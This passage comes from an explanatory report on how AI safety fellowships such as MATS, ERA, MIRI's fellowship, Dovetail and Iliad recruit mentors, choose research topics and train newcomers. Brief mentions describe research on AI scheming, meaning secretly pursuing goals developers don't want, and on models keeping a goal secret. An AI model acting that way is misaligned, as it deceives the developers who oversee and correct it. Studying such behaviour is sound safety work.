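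Kidd said money was not the obstacle that summer. MATS would give governance more of the winter program if more good mentors came forward, he said, and would try to support many of ERA's governance mentors if ERA disappeared. He also doubted whether people already good at machine learning experiments should move into governance, because there might be too few junior policy jobs and employers might prefer people with long experience of government.

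### ERA's different mix

The AI policy worker who had criticised the amount of interpretability at MATS didn't think the shortage was enough to explain the program's concentration on technical research. ERA planned for two-thirds of its 2024 fellows to work on governance or technical governance, which the critic took as a sign that MATS's concentration was part of its design. The critic wanted MATS to add many more governance mentors and move closer to ERA's mix, but accepted that this would be a big change.

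MATS could not have quickly given two-thirds of its places to governance at its existing size. In summer 2024 it had about 90 participants and 40 mentors, or 2.25 participants per mentor. At that ratio, 60 governance participants, two-thirds of the total, would have needed about 27 governance mentors. MATS had approached 25 people and ended up with four, who could have supervised about nine participants. To reach a two-thirds share with those four, MATS would have had to shrink the program to about 14 participants.

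In 2024, ERA also planned to help its fellows develop their project ideas before matching them with mentors, while MATS chose its mentors first. ERA could therefore admit someone with a good policy question before it knew who would supervise the work. The critic was right that a program can choose its mix, and MATS might have found more governance mentors with a method like ERA's. In the short run, though, some of the mentors MATS lacked were already working with ERA and the other fellowships.

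ERA had made a more drastic choice that year by dropping every subject except AI. A staff member explained that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers and that the AI fellows had the strongest record of continuing in their field. Two former research managers disputed this reasoning when ERA announced the 2024 program. One, who had managed AI governance research, pointed out that there had been more AI fellows, that they had been more senior on average, and that AI jobs had multiplied. The other, who had managed climate research, thought Cambridge's real advantage was that people working on different risks could meet there. The second manager did accept, with reservations, that junior people could find work more easily in AI safety and governance than in some other areas.

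Governance fellows were still the majority at ERA in 2026. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists seven people in technical AI safety, eight in technical governance and nine in AI governance, so 17 of the 24, or 71%, were in governance. Their subjects included criminal liability for companies that develop dangerous AI, the reporting of AI incidents in British public services, and what counts as "harmful manipulation" by a model. But at least three of the technical governance projects look much like ordinary safety research, including one that tests whether models can keep a goal secret. Counting those three as technical safety would reduce governance's share to 58%.

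### ChatGPT, Bletchley and the new institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when GovAI's fellowship was three years old and ERA had already run summer programs. MATS had almost certainly started looking for governance mentors by then, since its winter 2022–23 program was about to begin. ChatGPT's release therefore can't explain why governance programs existed or why MATS first wanted to add governance.

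Governments became much more involved the following year. Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as the British and American AI safety institutes were starting up. Newcomers to governance could now study rules and tests that officials were developing, and might later get jobs working on them. The critic cited the new institutes as a reason for MATS to change faster. Kidd welcomed them and knew two MATS alumni at the British one, but he thought it was still unclear how many policy researchers, as opposed to technical staff, the institutes would hire.

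MATS had its first real success in recruiting governance mentors soon after these events. They may have helped, but MATS had also approached more than three times as many people as it had for summer 2023. The new institutes could have made the mentor shortage worse for a while by hiring people who might otherwise have supervised newcomers.

### Governance, security and biosecurity at MATS

By winter 2024–25, MATS had a separate track for governance and strategy. The table shows how MATS later divided governance and the areas closest to it.

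| Cohort | Governance and strategy | Security and biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Governance and Strategy | None |
| Summer 2026 | Policy and Strategy; Technical Governance | Compute Infrastructure |
| Winter 2027 | Policy and Governance; Strategy and Forecasting | Systems Security; Biosecurity |

The extra tracks make the growth in governance look larger than it was. For winter 2027, MATS lists 56 streams, and 13 of them (23%) are in the governance track, the strategy track or both. In winter 2024–25, 16% of accepted mentors worked in that area, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because several mentors can share a stream. Most places also remained in technical work, since the great majority of people offered places for summer 2026 had chosen the Empirical track, sometimes along with others.

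Policy and Governance includes the study of institutions and regulations, and of technical systems that would make rules enforceable. Strategy and Forecasting is about how AI development is likely to unfold, including how soon and how fast. Systems Security is about protecting the computers that run advanced AI, for example by stopping thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). One stream, under Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman, is in both the governance and security tracks. Biosecurity, the newest track outside governance, covers defences against dangerous pathogens and tests of whether AI could help someone make one. Seven of its nine streams are also listed under Empirical, so much of the track is still research on AI models.

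Some governance mentors were people MATS already knew as technical researchers. In summer 2024, MATS listed Stephen Casper among its interpretability mentors. According to MATS's *Stephen Casper*, he is now an assistant professor at Harvard and has a stream under Policy and Governance. Its projects include making openly downloadable models harder to misuse and checking laws for technical ambiguities and loopholes. Ngo moved in the opposite direction. MATS had wanted him as a governance mentor in 2022, but his winter 2027 stream is under Theory.

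MATS has also widened its search for applicants. In its call for winter 2027, it features the governance track and encourages policy professionals to apply, particularly those who know about national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy. MATS still expects them to understand the technology well enough to work with AI systems.

### MIRI changes its strategy

MIRI began to reduce its alignment research in late 2020, after its leaders lost hope in the projects they had started in 2017. It turned towards public awareness and governance research in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research, and that it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

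Bourgon explained that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, so they thought dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. MIRI had also become more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky's call in *TIME* magazine for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was better received than MIRI expected. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon also attended a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

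Bourgon still considered policy work very unlikely to prevent disaster, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. MIRI's reasons differed from those of people who left agent foundations for experiments on language models. Its leaders wanted governments to stop advanced AI development until researchers understood it far better, and they hadn't concluded that experiments would solve the problem.

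One MIRI staff member disagreed, writing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that they wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. They favoured technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and thought MIRI's experience with agent foundations could help. An outside reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

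MIRI's technical governance team does much of the kind of work the dissenting staff member wanted, but in support of a halt. Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who helped develop this work at MIRI, had been through MATS, and Thiergart now helps lead a MATS stream on security. In December 2025, *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications for an eight-week fellowship with the team. It would pay $1,200 a week and take place mostly online after a first week in Berkeley.

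Fellows could choose a project from the team's list or design one related to its agenda. The suggested topics included the American president's legal powers to halt AI development, ways to monitor chip factories, the details of a limit on how fast groups of AI chips can exchange data with the outside world, and lessons from arms control about building trust between rival countries. In spring 2026, Robi Rahman, a researcher on the team, used SPAR to offer a similar project on trust.

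A simplified calculation shows why such a limit might work. Suppose several groups of chips train a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, and after each training step every group has to send out a two-byte correction for each number, or two trillion bytes. If the limit is a billion bytes a second, each exchange takes about 33 minutes, and 100,000 steps would take more than six years. Answering users' questions needs far less communication, because a page of text is only a few thousand bytes. Inspectors could therefore let a country keep using its chips while making it very slow to combine them for a large training run.

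The limit would be much weaker if the groups could train separately for long periods and exchange corrections only occasionally. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same run would need 200 exchanges, which would take less than five days in total. As an ERA fellow in summer 2026, Joshua Obayomi investigated the related question of whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to spread training across distant computers, and what that would mean for verifying limits on computing power. Answering questions like these requires technical knowledge, but the answers matter because of the treaty they might support.

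MIRI's recruitment methods had changed less than its subject matter. Finding full-time staff was a main aim of both the 2015 summer program and the 2026 fellowship, and both taught MIRI's own agenda. MIRI expected more preparation from fellowship applicants, since strong ones would already have experience in research or policy. The fellowship ran in summer 2026, and MIRI has no plans to repeat it soon. MIRI's *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* includes the fellows' reading lists for other newcomers to use after an introductory course.

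## What became of agent foundations after the shift?

Agent foundations shrank to a small part of a much larger field, but newcomers could still study it. In winter 2024–25, 10 of the 77 MATS participants were in the "agency" track, which also covered other subjects, so at most 10 were working on agent foundations. By comparison, MIRI's summer program had 14 attendees in 2016.

These headcounts don't measure how much time people spent on agent foundations. The 2016 program set aside five days for MIRI's research, or 70 person-days for its 14 participants. A MATS participant works full-time for at least ten weeks, or about 50 working days, so two people doing agent foundations there would have spent about 100 days on it. According to Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Dovetail's first four fellows worked a total of about 1,000 hours that winter, or about 125 eight-hour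 days. MIRI also ran workshops and paid for reading groups in its early years, so newcomers may not have spent more time on the subject in 2024–25 than in 2016, but some were still working on it.

Agent foundations made up a very small share of the larger programs. SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026, and its subject labels didn't include agent foundations, though about three projects came close. Paul Rapoport planned to build a learning agent that could handle Newcomb-like problems, which are decision theory problems where someone has already predicted what the agent will choose. Joar Skalse offered two projects on reward functions, the formulas used to score a learning agent's behaviour. One was to define mathematically how "agentic" a reward function is, and the other was to find safe ways to optimise a reward function that leaves out some of what people care about.

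### MIRI's researchers after 2024

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they grew more doubtful that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or letting it continue as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella.

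Abram Demski was one of the researchers who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that MIRI's decision process, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He hadn't yet found funding and had opened a Patreon account so readers could pay for his work.

By 2026 some of the earlier team were working together again at Resolution, which concentrates on automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the new team's members as himself, Demski, Kaarel Hänni, and Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, who both took part in MIRI's 2015 workshops. The team hopes to use AI to speed up its own work. Its first projects ask what concepts are, what makes trust and authority legitimate, and how to give game theory better foundations. It plans to hire interns and junior researchers after it has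 recruited more experienced people.

### Where newcomers could study theory

Most of the other openings in 2025 and 2026 were small. MATS had streams under Demski and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Dovetail ran its own fellowship. Kabir Kumar's organisation, AI-Plans, ran the Moonshot Alignment Program online. PIBBSS (2026) recruited researchers from other disciplines, and Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, started a taught course and a research fellowship.

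| Program | What participants study | Skills asked for | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's MATS stream, summer 2026 | When people can justifiably trust AI systems | Philosophy and mathematics | Part of a cohort of 120 |
| ARC's MATS stream, summer 2026 | A systematic theory for explaining neural networks | Strong mathematics | Part of the same cohort |
| Moonshot, August–September 2025 | Alignment methods that would still work for a superintelligence | Basic knowledge of the chosen track | About 15 |
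| PIBBSS fellowship, 2026 | Problems where the participant's own field meets AI safety | Research experience at PhD level or similar | About 20 per cohort |
| Dovetail, 2025 | Theorems about agents and their environments | Readiness for graduate mathematics | About 4 to 6 |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | Introduction to technical alignment, including agent foundations | Mathematics, usually from a degree in a mathematical subject | 16 |

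Demski told applicants that their fit would be roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A good philosopher would struggle to produce proofs with almost no mathematics, and a mathematician who lacked philosophy might not see which theorems were worth proving. ARC's stream is theoretical but isn't agent foundations, because it studies trained networks.

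Dovetail's work is closer to MIRI's old research. One project it suggested in 2025 was to extend a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about how much a controller can reduce uncertainty. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, so that its position has one bit of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A controller can flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller has no information about the position, neither action makes the position more predictable. Now give it a sensor that is right 90% of the time, and let it flip the switch whenever the sensor reads 1. The switch ends up at 0 with a probability of 90%, and the remaining entropy is

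−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The controller has removed about 0.53 bits of entropy, exactly as much information as the sensor gives about the switch. No controller can do better, because the theorem limits the reduction in entropy to the best reduction possible without a sensor plus the information the sensor provides.

The theorem covers a single action. A fellow could try to extend it to a series of actions, where the early ones affect what the controller observes later. A fellow could also replace entropy with utility, a measure of how much the agent values the outcome, which might show how well an agent can do with a given amount of knowledge about its surroundings. Dovetail also suggested adapting the theorem about agents' world models that Santiago Cifuentes later extended as a fellow. It advertised another ten-week fellowship for 2026, on agent foundations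 and world models.

The Moonshot program attracted far more interest than it could handle. In *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, Kumar (2025) asked for at least ten hours a week and offered four main tracks, two of them in agent foundations. Demski and Cole Wyeth were among the mentors. Although 298 people signed up, only about 15 took part. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, Kumar mostly blames his own organisation. He had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else on his team could write it. The reading guides were also much harder to prepare than he expected, because he and his colleagues first had to learn a lot of the mathematics. The program started two weeks late. The sign-ups show some demand for theory, but signing up took little effort and not all of the tracks were theoretical.

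PIBBSS, originally short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Its three-month fellowship has produced over 73 alumni since 2022, from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and economics. Not all fellows do theory, and PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship lists more technical support for experiments among the improvements needed. PrincInt has also advertised two-year posts in Toronto, jointly with the Fields Institute, for more senior mathematicians to work on the mathematical foundations of interpretability.

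Iliad's programs grew fastest. Iliad describes its month-long Intensive as having "more math and less coding" than ARENA, and admitted 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026. The course has 20 one-day modules, and in the one on reinforcement learning, students could choose between a sheet of theoretical problems and ARENA's introductory material. Iliad also started a three-month fellowship that June and planned another for September. It then added three cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because it had many good applicants and thought little time remained before very powerful AI (Iliad, 2026).

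Theory in general therefore recovered more than agent foundations did. Iliad's first announcement lists agent foundations alongside learning theory, interpretability and scalable oversight. Much of this teaching, like ARC's stream and the posts in Toronto, applies mathematics to the kind of systems that companies build, whereas MIRI had taught newcomers about idealised agents.

### MATS drops "Theory" from its name

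MATS began as ML Alignment Theory Scholars and later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Alignment Forum's *SERI MATS* gives its current name as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Ryan Kidd's online profile uses the new name for the chief executive post Kidd has held since 2026. MATS (2026) also uses it in an analysis of applicants dated 10 May, though its Substack page kept the old name.

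MATS doesn't appear to have published a reason for the change. It had added a security track by summer 2025, so the new name may describe the program better. A wish to attract governance researchers explains the change less convincingly, because Kidd had suspected that the word "alignment" put some of them off, and MATS kept that word. Theory continued at MATS after the change. The analysis from May lists it among the five tracks open to applicants for summer 2026, and it is still a track for winter 2027.

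### Was the decline a loss?

John Wentworth, a theorist who has mentored at MATS, thinks that alignment researchers mostly choose problems because they are easy. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months in a program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces small but visible results, and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that Bob has made progress, but not whether the progress matters. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their problems are important.

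Wentworth also thinks newcomers turn away from a hard problem within seconds if they see no way to start. He largely blames recruitment through university effective altruism groups, and would prefer people with about the technical skill of a physics PhD graduate. He said he had met people at Iliad's conference who could make progress on the hard problems.

Dovetail's experience supports the part of his argument about time. Its first fellows wrote explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair explained that a newcomer can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse an experiment in three months, which often makes a coherent paper even if the result is unexpected. Agent foundations seems to take longer. Dovetail estimated that people need about six weeks to learn the background, which leaves four weeks for research in a ten-week fellowship.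 Altair partly blamed his own lack of skill, since he knew of others who had reached similar goals in three months.

A short program can give its theorists more time, however. MATS participants can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied. Theorists still have to show promise in the first ten to twelve weeks, when experimenters are more likely to have results.

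The way MATS chose mentors for winter 2024–25 gives less support to Wentworth's view. MATS accepted 6 of the 15 mentors who applied in the agency track, or 40%, close to the 44% it accepted overall, although only one of its 12 advisers worked on agent foundations. It had paid special attention to specialists' ratings in some neglected areas. The figures don't show whether agent foundations researchers were accepted at the same rate as others in the track.

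Supporters of experiments reply that easier problems are often the right ones to work on. Shlegeris had valued quick feedback in teaching, and Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case about research. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks. He expected alignment to work the same way, so he was sceptical of ARC's attempt to solve it with mathematical proofs.

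Gillen answers that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and use that reasoning in their designs, but AI researchers can't yet do this. He wants a theory that helps people ask precise questions about how a superintelligence will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Experiments on today's models give quick feedback, but if Gillen is right, much of that feedback comes from systems unlike the ones that matter most.

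Other members of LessWrong, where Wentworth's essay appeared, criticised it in later reviews. One called much of what Wentworth objected to "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning that researchers sensibly chose problems they could make progress on. The same reviewer said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS participants, and cited Leo Gao, another former MATS mentor, for the point that most work in many fields is poor but a few people do good work anyway. A more favourable reviewer found the essay insightful but doubted that everyone should tackle the central problem directly. This reviewer thought people with good judgement can also do great work by following their curiosity.

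Wentworth's explanation doesn't account for what happened at MIRI. Soares and Yudkowsky had worked on these problems for years and didn't need quick results to impress a funder. They stopped supporting the team because they thought too little time was left. Iliad had the same worry but responded by training theorists faster. Gillen agrees with MIRI's leaders that agent foundations is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, but he thinks the same of most AI safety research. He thinks delaying or stopping the race is more important. If governments agreed to the halt that MIRI now wants, theorists would have more time, and the shortage of people trained in agent foundations would become a more serious problem.

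## Did the available mentors decide what newcomers worked on?

At MATS, the available mentors largely decided what newcomers worked on, but MATS chose those mentors. In winter 2024–25 it accepted fewer than half of the researchers who applied to mentor, and it was most selective in interpretability, which had the most applicants to mentor. If MATS had divided its 77 participants among research areas in proportion to the number of mentor applicants in each, about 12 places would have gone to a different area.

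MATS publishes more data on this than any other program, though its figures can't settle the question for written courses.

### How a participant gets a topic

MATS calls its procedure a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, the advisers rate prospective mentors, the mentors choose participants, and participants often choose their specific projects. MATS oversees every step. It lets mentors choose participants because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their research.

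Mentors' standards differ a great deal. According to MATS, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants in winter 2023–24, and the previous summer one mentor accepted nobody because no application was good enough. Each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2026, when MATS introduced a central review. About 2,200 people applied that summer, and only about 600 got as far as applying to particular streams, so MATS now turns away most applicants before any mentor sees them. Mentors still rank the rest, and for the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS combines those rankings with the applicants' own rankings of streams. Applicants therefore have some say in which mentor they get, but only among mentors whom MATS has accepted.

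How much control participants have over their research depends on the mentor. When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 participants, about a quarter said they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the remaining half were somewhere in between. The following winter, mentors most commonly "shaped" their participants' research, as MATS put it. One participant complained that the direction was too open-ended and that they were mostly on their own.

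The streams offered in 2026 varied in the same way. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Abram Demski planned to discuss the current state of his research with participants and agree on a topic by the second week. In the autumn, one stream studied scheming, which is when an AI system secretly works towards goals its developers don't want. Its mentors set the general direction in advance. MATS told applicants that a biosecurity mentor in the same cohort offered "wide latitude", including for ideas the mentor hadn't thought of, but kept the right to approve the project.

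Even participants with total creative control rarely leave their mentor's research area. In 2023, they had still applied to a particular mentor, who had often tested them on a problem from the mentor's own subject. Jessica Rumbelow, for example, asked applicants what they could discover about a model's training data if they could see only its outputs. Some participants in summer 2023 did work with people from other streams, and a few changed mentors. But we can usually infer a cohort's broad research areas from its mentors' areas, though not the individual projects.

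Mentors also influence what kind of person gets in. One mentor wrote in an online discussion that they had deliberately picked people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling they had to produce something visible. In the same discussion, an applicant with no coding skills said it was hard to find a mentor like that, because most seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses.

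### Choosing among 87 mentors

Up to the winter 2023–24 program, MATS's executives reviewed prospective mentors themselves. They considered each person's experience, what that person would otherwise do with the time, how much the person's agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, and whether it could lead to a new approach if the existing ones failed. Choosing mentors therefore already meant choosing topics. After that program, MATS decided to set up a board of senior researchers to improve these decisions and make MATS more accountable for them.

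For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS. Together they expected to take 223 participants, but MATS planned to admit 80. The advisers rated each prospective mentor from 1 to 10 and could recommend how many participants that person should have. The median prospective mentor received ratings from four advisers.

MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It chose among those rated between 5 and 7 by picking people who would make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its group of advisers was still biased. It also made exceptions, such as accepting a very prominent researcher who came forward late. Some mentors took fewer people than MATS offered them, so it gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on a waiting list. It ended up with 77 participants.

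| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Participants | Participants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| All tracks | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

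(MATS's breakdown by track leaves out one of the 87 applicants.)

If the supply of mentors had set the mix by itself, each track's share of participants would have matched its share of mentor applicants. Interpretability would have received

24/86 × 77 ≈ 21.5

places, and it got 18. The same calculation gives oversight and control about 16 places and evaluations about 12.5, but they got 24 and 17. Governance and agency would have had about 13.4 each instead of 8 and 10. Adding up the gains, about 12 places, or one in six, went to a different track from the one that supply alone would predict.

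So the supply of mentors predicts most of the mix, but the errors are large for the smaller tracks. Governance had 40% fewer participants than its share of mentor applicants would have given it. Because MATS didn't publish the 223 requested places by track, this rough calculation assumes that mentors in every track wanted the same number of participants. It also leaves out potential mentors who didn't apply. Some may have expected MATS to turn them down, and MATS had made a special effort to encourage those in governance.

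Interpretability lost places when MATS chose mentors, while governance lost them when MATS set the size of each mentor's stream. MATS accepted governance mentors at close to the average rate. If every accepted mentor had received the same number of participants, interpretability would have had about 14 participants and governance about 12. Interpretability had 18 because its mentors had larger streams than average, and governance had 8 because its mentors averaged only 1.3 participants each. MATS based stream sizes on the advisers' ratings and recommendations and on what each mentor wanted, and its figures don't show which of these kept the governance streams small.

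MATS had already decided to reduce interpretability's share, so the low acceptance rate for interpretability applicants was probably deliberate. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the advisers. They may have rated these applicants lower, or MATS may have passed over those who scored between 5 and 7.

Ryan Kidd had said earlier in 2024 that there was a shortage of governance mentors, but that winter MATS turned down nine of the 15 people who applied to be one. Kidd had asked for more *good* mentors, so he may still have been right, but by then MATS was no longer short of people willing to mentor.

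### Who advised MATS

MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The panel's make-up therefore depended partly on who had time, as the choice of mentors did. Most advisers worked in several fields, so the counts below overlap. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and six on interpretability. Five worked on evaluations or demonstrations, and five on governance, national security or information security. Only three worked on scalable oversight, and three on cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment.

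One objection is that the choice of advisers already reflects a view of which research matters. If half the panel works on control, the panel may easily see the value of another control project, but nobody on it can properly judge an unfamiliar agenda. MATS accepted that this could be a problem, and partly for that reason kept some discretion over applicants rated between 5 and 7.

The results don't fit the simplest version of this objection, that advisers favour their own field. Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, which had the lowest acceptance rate. Agency had fewer advisers than governance but the same acceptance rate.

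Most advisers concentrated on applicants from their own fields, so different people judged different tracks. Suppose interpretability researchers give a good applicant 6, while control researchers give an equally good applicant 7. Under MATS's rule, the control applicant gets in almost automatically and the interpretability applicant has to compete for one of the remaining places. Differences in strictness between fields could therefore change the research portfolio without anyone intending it. Advisers' ratings by track would help show whether this happened, but MATS hasn't published them.

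MATS at first kept the advisers' names secret as well, because it thought they would be more honest if they didn't fear a public backlash. A commenter objected that totals by field gave outsiders almost no help in judging whether to trust the panel, and that names would be much more useful. MATS compared its practice to anonymous peer review. The commenter replied that anonymous review is a fairly recent invention in science and doesn't have a great record.

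MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers; the other two asked not to be named. The ten included Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Ethan Perez, who had all been MATS mentors. MATS ignored any ratings advisers gave themselves, but existing mentors did help choose new ones. This could have kept large research areas large, but it evidently didn't do so for interpretability, even though Nanda and Sharkey both worked in it. For summer 2025 MATS added five more advisers. Two of them, Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, study how AI systems might cooperate, a subject that had only two advisers on the first panel.

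### One mentor with ten participants

A research area's share can also depend heavily on one mentor. In winter 2023–24, Kidd classed 44% of participants' research as interpretability, or about 28 of the 63 participants. Ten of the 63 worked under Nanda. When people discussed that winter's results, Nanda pointed out that a count of mentors can mislead because he had far more participants than most mentors did.

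If all ten did interpretability, leaving them out gives

(28 − 10) / (63 − 10) = 18/53 ≈ 34%.

This would have been interpretability's share if MATS had run the program without Nanda's stream and left the ten places empty. But MATS would probably have filled them, because it couldn't afford all the participants its mentors wanted that winter. If all ten places had gone to other areas, interpretability's share would have been 18/63, or about 29%. If other interpretability mentors had taken all ten, it would have stayed at 44%. Nanda's presence therefore raised the share by between 0 and 15 percentage points.

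By comparison, the six mentors in the agency track had ten participants between them a year later. So the number of mentors in an area only partly shows how many newcomers it can take. MATS had to decide, for example, whether an eighth participant under an experienced mentor was worth more than a first participant under a new one. Nanda could probably take ten partly because beginners in his subject get quick feedback and so depend less on their mentor.

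### A surplus of mentors and a shortage of supervisors

In 2022 the organisers of MATS considered mentors' time their main constraint and accepted everyone who offered to mentor. For winter 2025–26 they accepted 27% of those who offered.

| Cohort | Participants | Mentors | Participants per mentor | Mentor acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | 44% |
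| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | About 50% |
| Winter 2025–26 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | Not given |

The 100% rate means less than it seems to, because there were only seven mentors that summer and the organisers may well have approached them personally. The rate also didn't fall steadily. For summer 2025, MATS reported 115 prospective mentors and 57 who took part, a slightly higher proportion than the winter before. The overall change is still large. Between the summers of 2022 and 2026, the number of mentors grew about 14-fold and participants about fourfold. Many of the 100 mentors in 2026 shared streams, and some probably supervised very little, so the 2026 ratio of mentors to participants exaggerates how much attention each participant got. With its first autumn program, MATS announced that it would run three cohorts a year instead of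 two to make room for more people.

Surprisingly, then, MATS's own research found a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people the field needed. The resulting report, which MATS published as an update to *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, concluded that many talented juniors were entering the field but that organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Even well-funded organisations couldn't simply hire more juniors, because each senior researcher can guide only a few before the quality of supervision drops.

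Organisations had responded by hiring mainly people who needed little supervision. They relied less on credentials or publications than on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. Some large organisations, however, had enough supervisors but couldn't get permission to create new posts.

The report summarizes impressions from interviews and does not measure the shortage. MATS chose whom to interview and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. MATS also benefits from the conclusion, since the report goes on to say that fellowships are crucial because they let employers watch candidates at work. But the finding is plausible, and it is compatible with a surplus of mentors at MATS.

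The main reason is that mentoring at MATS is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. MATS asks mentors for at least an hour a week with each participant over 10 to 12 weeks. In winter 2023–24, the median participant communicated with their mentor for two hours a week. MATS pays for the participants and provides research managers, who help plan projects and deal with obstacles. An employer has to pay the new person's salary and supervise them full-time, perhaps for years.

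In MATS's survey of its winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that taking on even one more participant would slow down their own projects. Some would have mentored for another program if MATS hadn't existed, so part of MATS's surplus may have left another program short of mentors. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running two programs that winter.

The applicants also aren't all senior in the sense employers meant, which was being able to set a research agenda and work without guidance. Some MATS mentors are fairly new to the field. Rumbelow, for example, was a participant in summer 2022 and a mentor by winter 2023–24. Cases like this suggest that MATS produces some of its own mentors. It also gives existing mentors practice. One mentor from that winter thought the experience had advanced their development as a mentor by three to six months, and planned to take two or three interns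 the next summer instead of one or two.

MATS's problem has therefore changed from finding enough mentors to choosing between them, though later in governance than in technical research. The availability of mentors explains well what the first cohorts worked on, because an area without a willing mentor had no participants. By 2024, an area could have plenty of willing mentors and still shrink. Across the field as a whole, however, supervision is still scarce, which affects the kind of research newcomers learn to do.

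Organisations with little time for supervision want what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments within an established agenda. A ten-week project under a mentor prepares people well for that work. A MATS staff member acknowledged in an online discussion that a growing number of its mentors care mainly about how well people carry out research, and less about whether they understand the wider strategy of AI safety, and considered this an advantage. A critic replied that large organisations naturally press MATS to supply people who can carry out research, but that the field also needs people who can lead it.

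In its report, MATS partly agrees with the critic and suggests that the field might gain more from people who set new agendas than from more people working on existing ones. Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors, MATS's term for people who create entirely new approaches, to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments. Some had already noticed that senior engineers get more out of AI agents than juniors do, because the seniors can tell when code is badly designed. If these organisations are right, newcomers will need to learn to judge which research is worth doing, which is difficult when the mentor has already chosen the agenda. Several employers also told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently.

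These predictions may be wrong. MATS told a reader who asked that it hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 report had held up. Its impression was that the same types of role still existed and that employers now wanted Iterators with much better judgement about what to work on.

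## How much did participants, funders and employers steer the content?

Participants had the most say in programs that let them propose their own projects. Funders mainly affected how many people a program could admit, although their opinion of the mentors also mattered at MATS. Employers' influence is harder to isolate, because many MATS mentors worked for the companies that participants hoped to join.

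The best evidence on what newcomers choose for themselves comes from AI Safety Camp, which has mostly run without senior mentors.

### The first camp

Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had been studying AI safety online for about a year, was looking for people to do research with. In late 2017, a group of volunteers formed around her idea for a research retreat. They wanted to train researchers without using much of the experts' time. Under their original plan for AI Safety Research Camp, as it was then called, participants would propose projects and experts would help refine the proposals. The projects would fall within four areas the plan listed, which were agent foundations, machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values.

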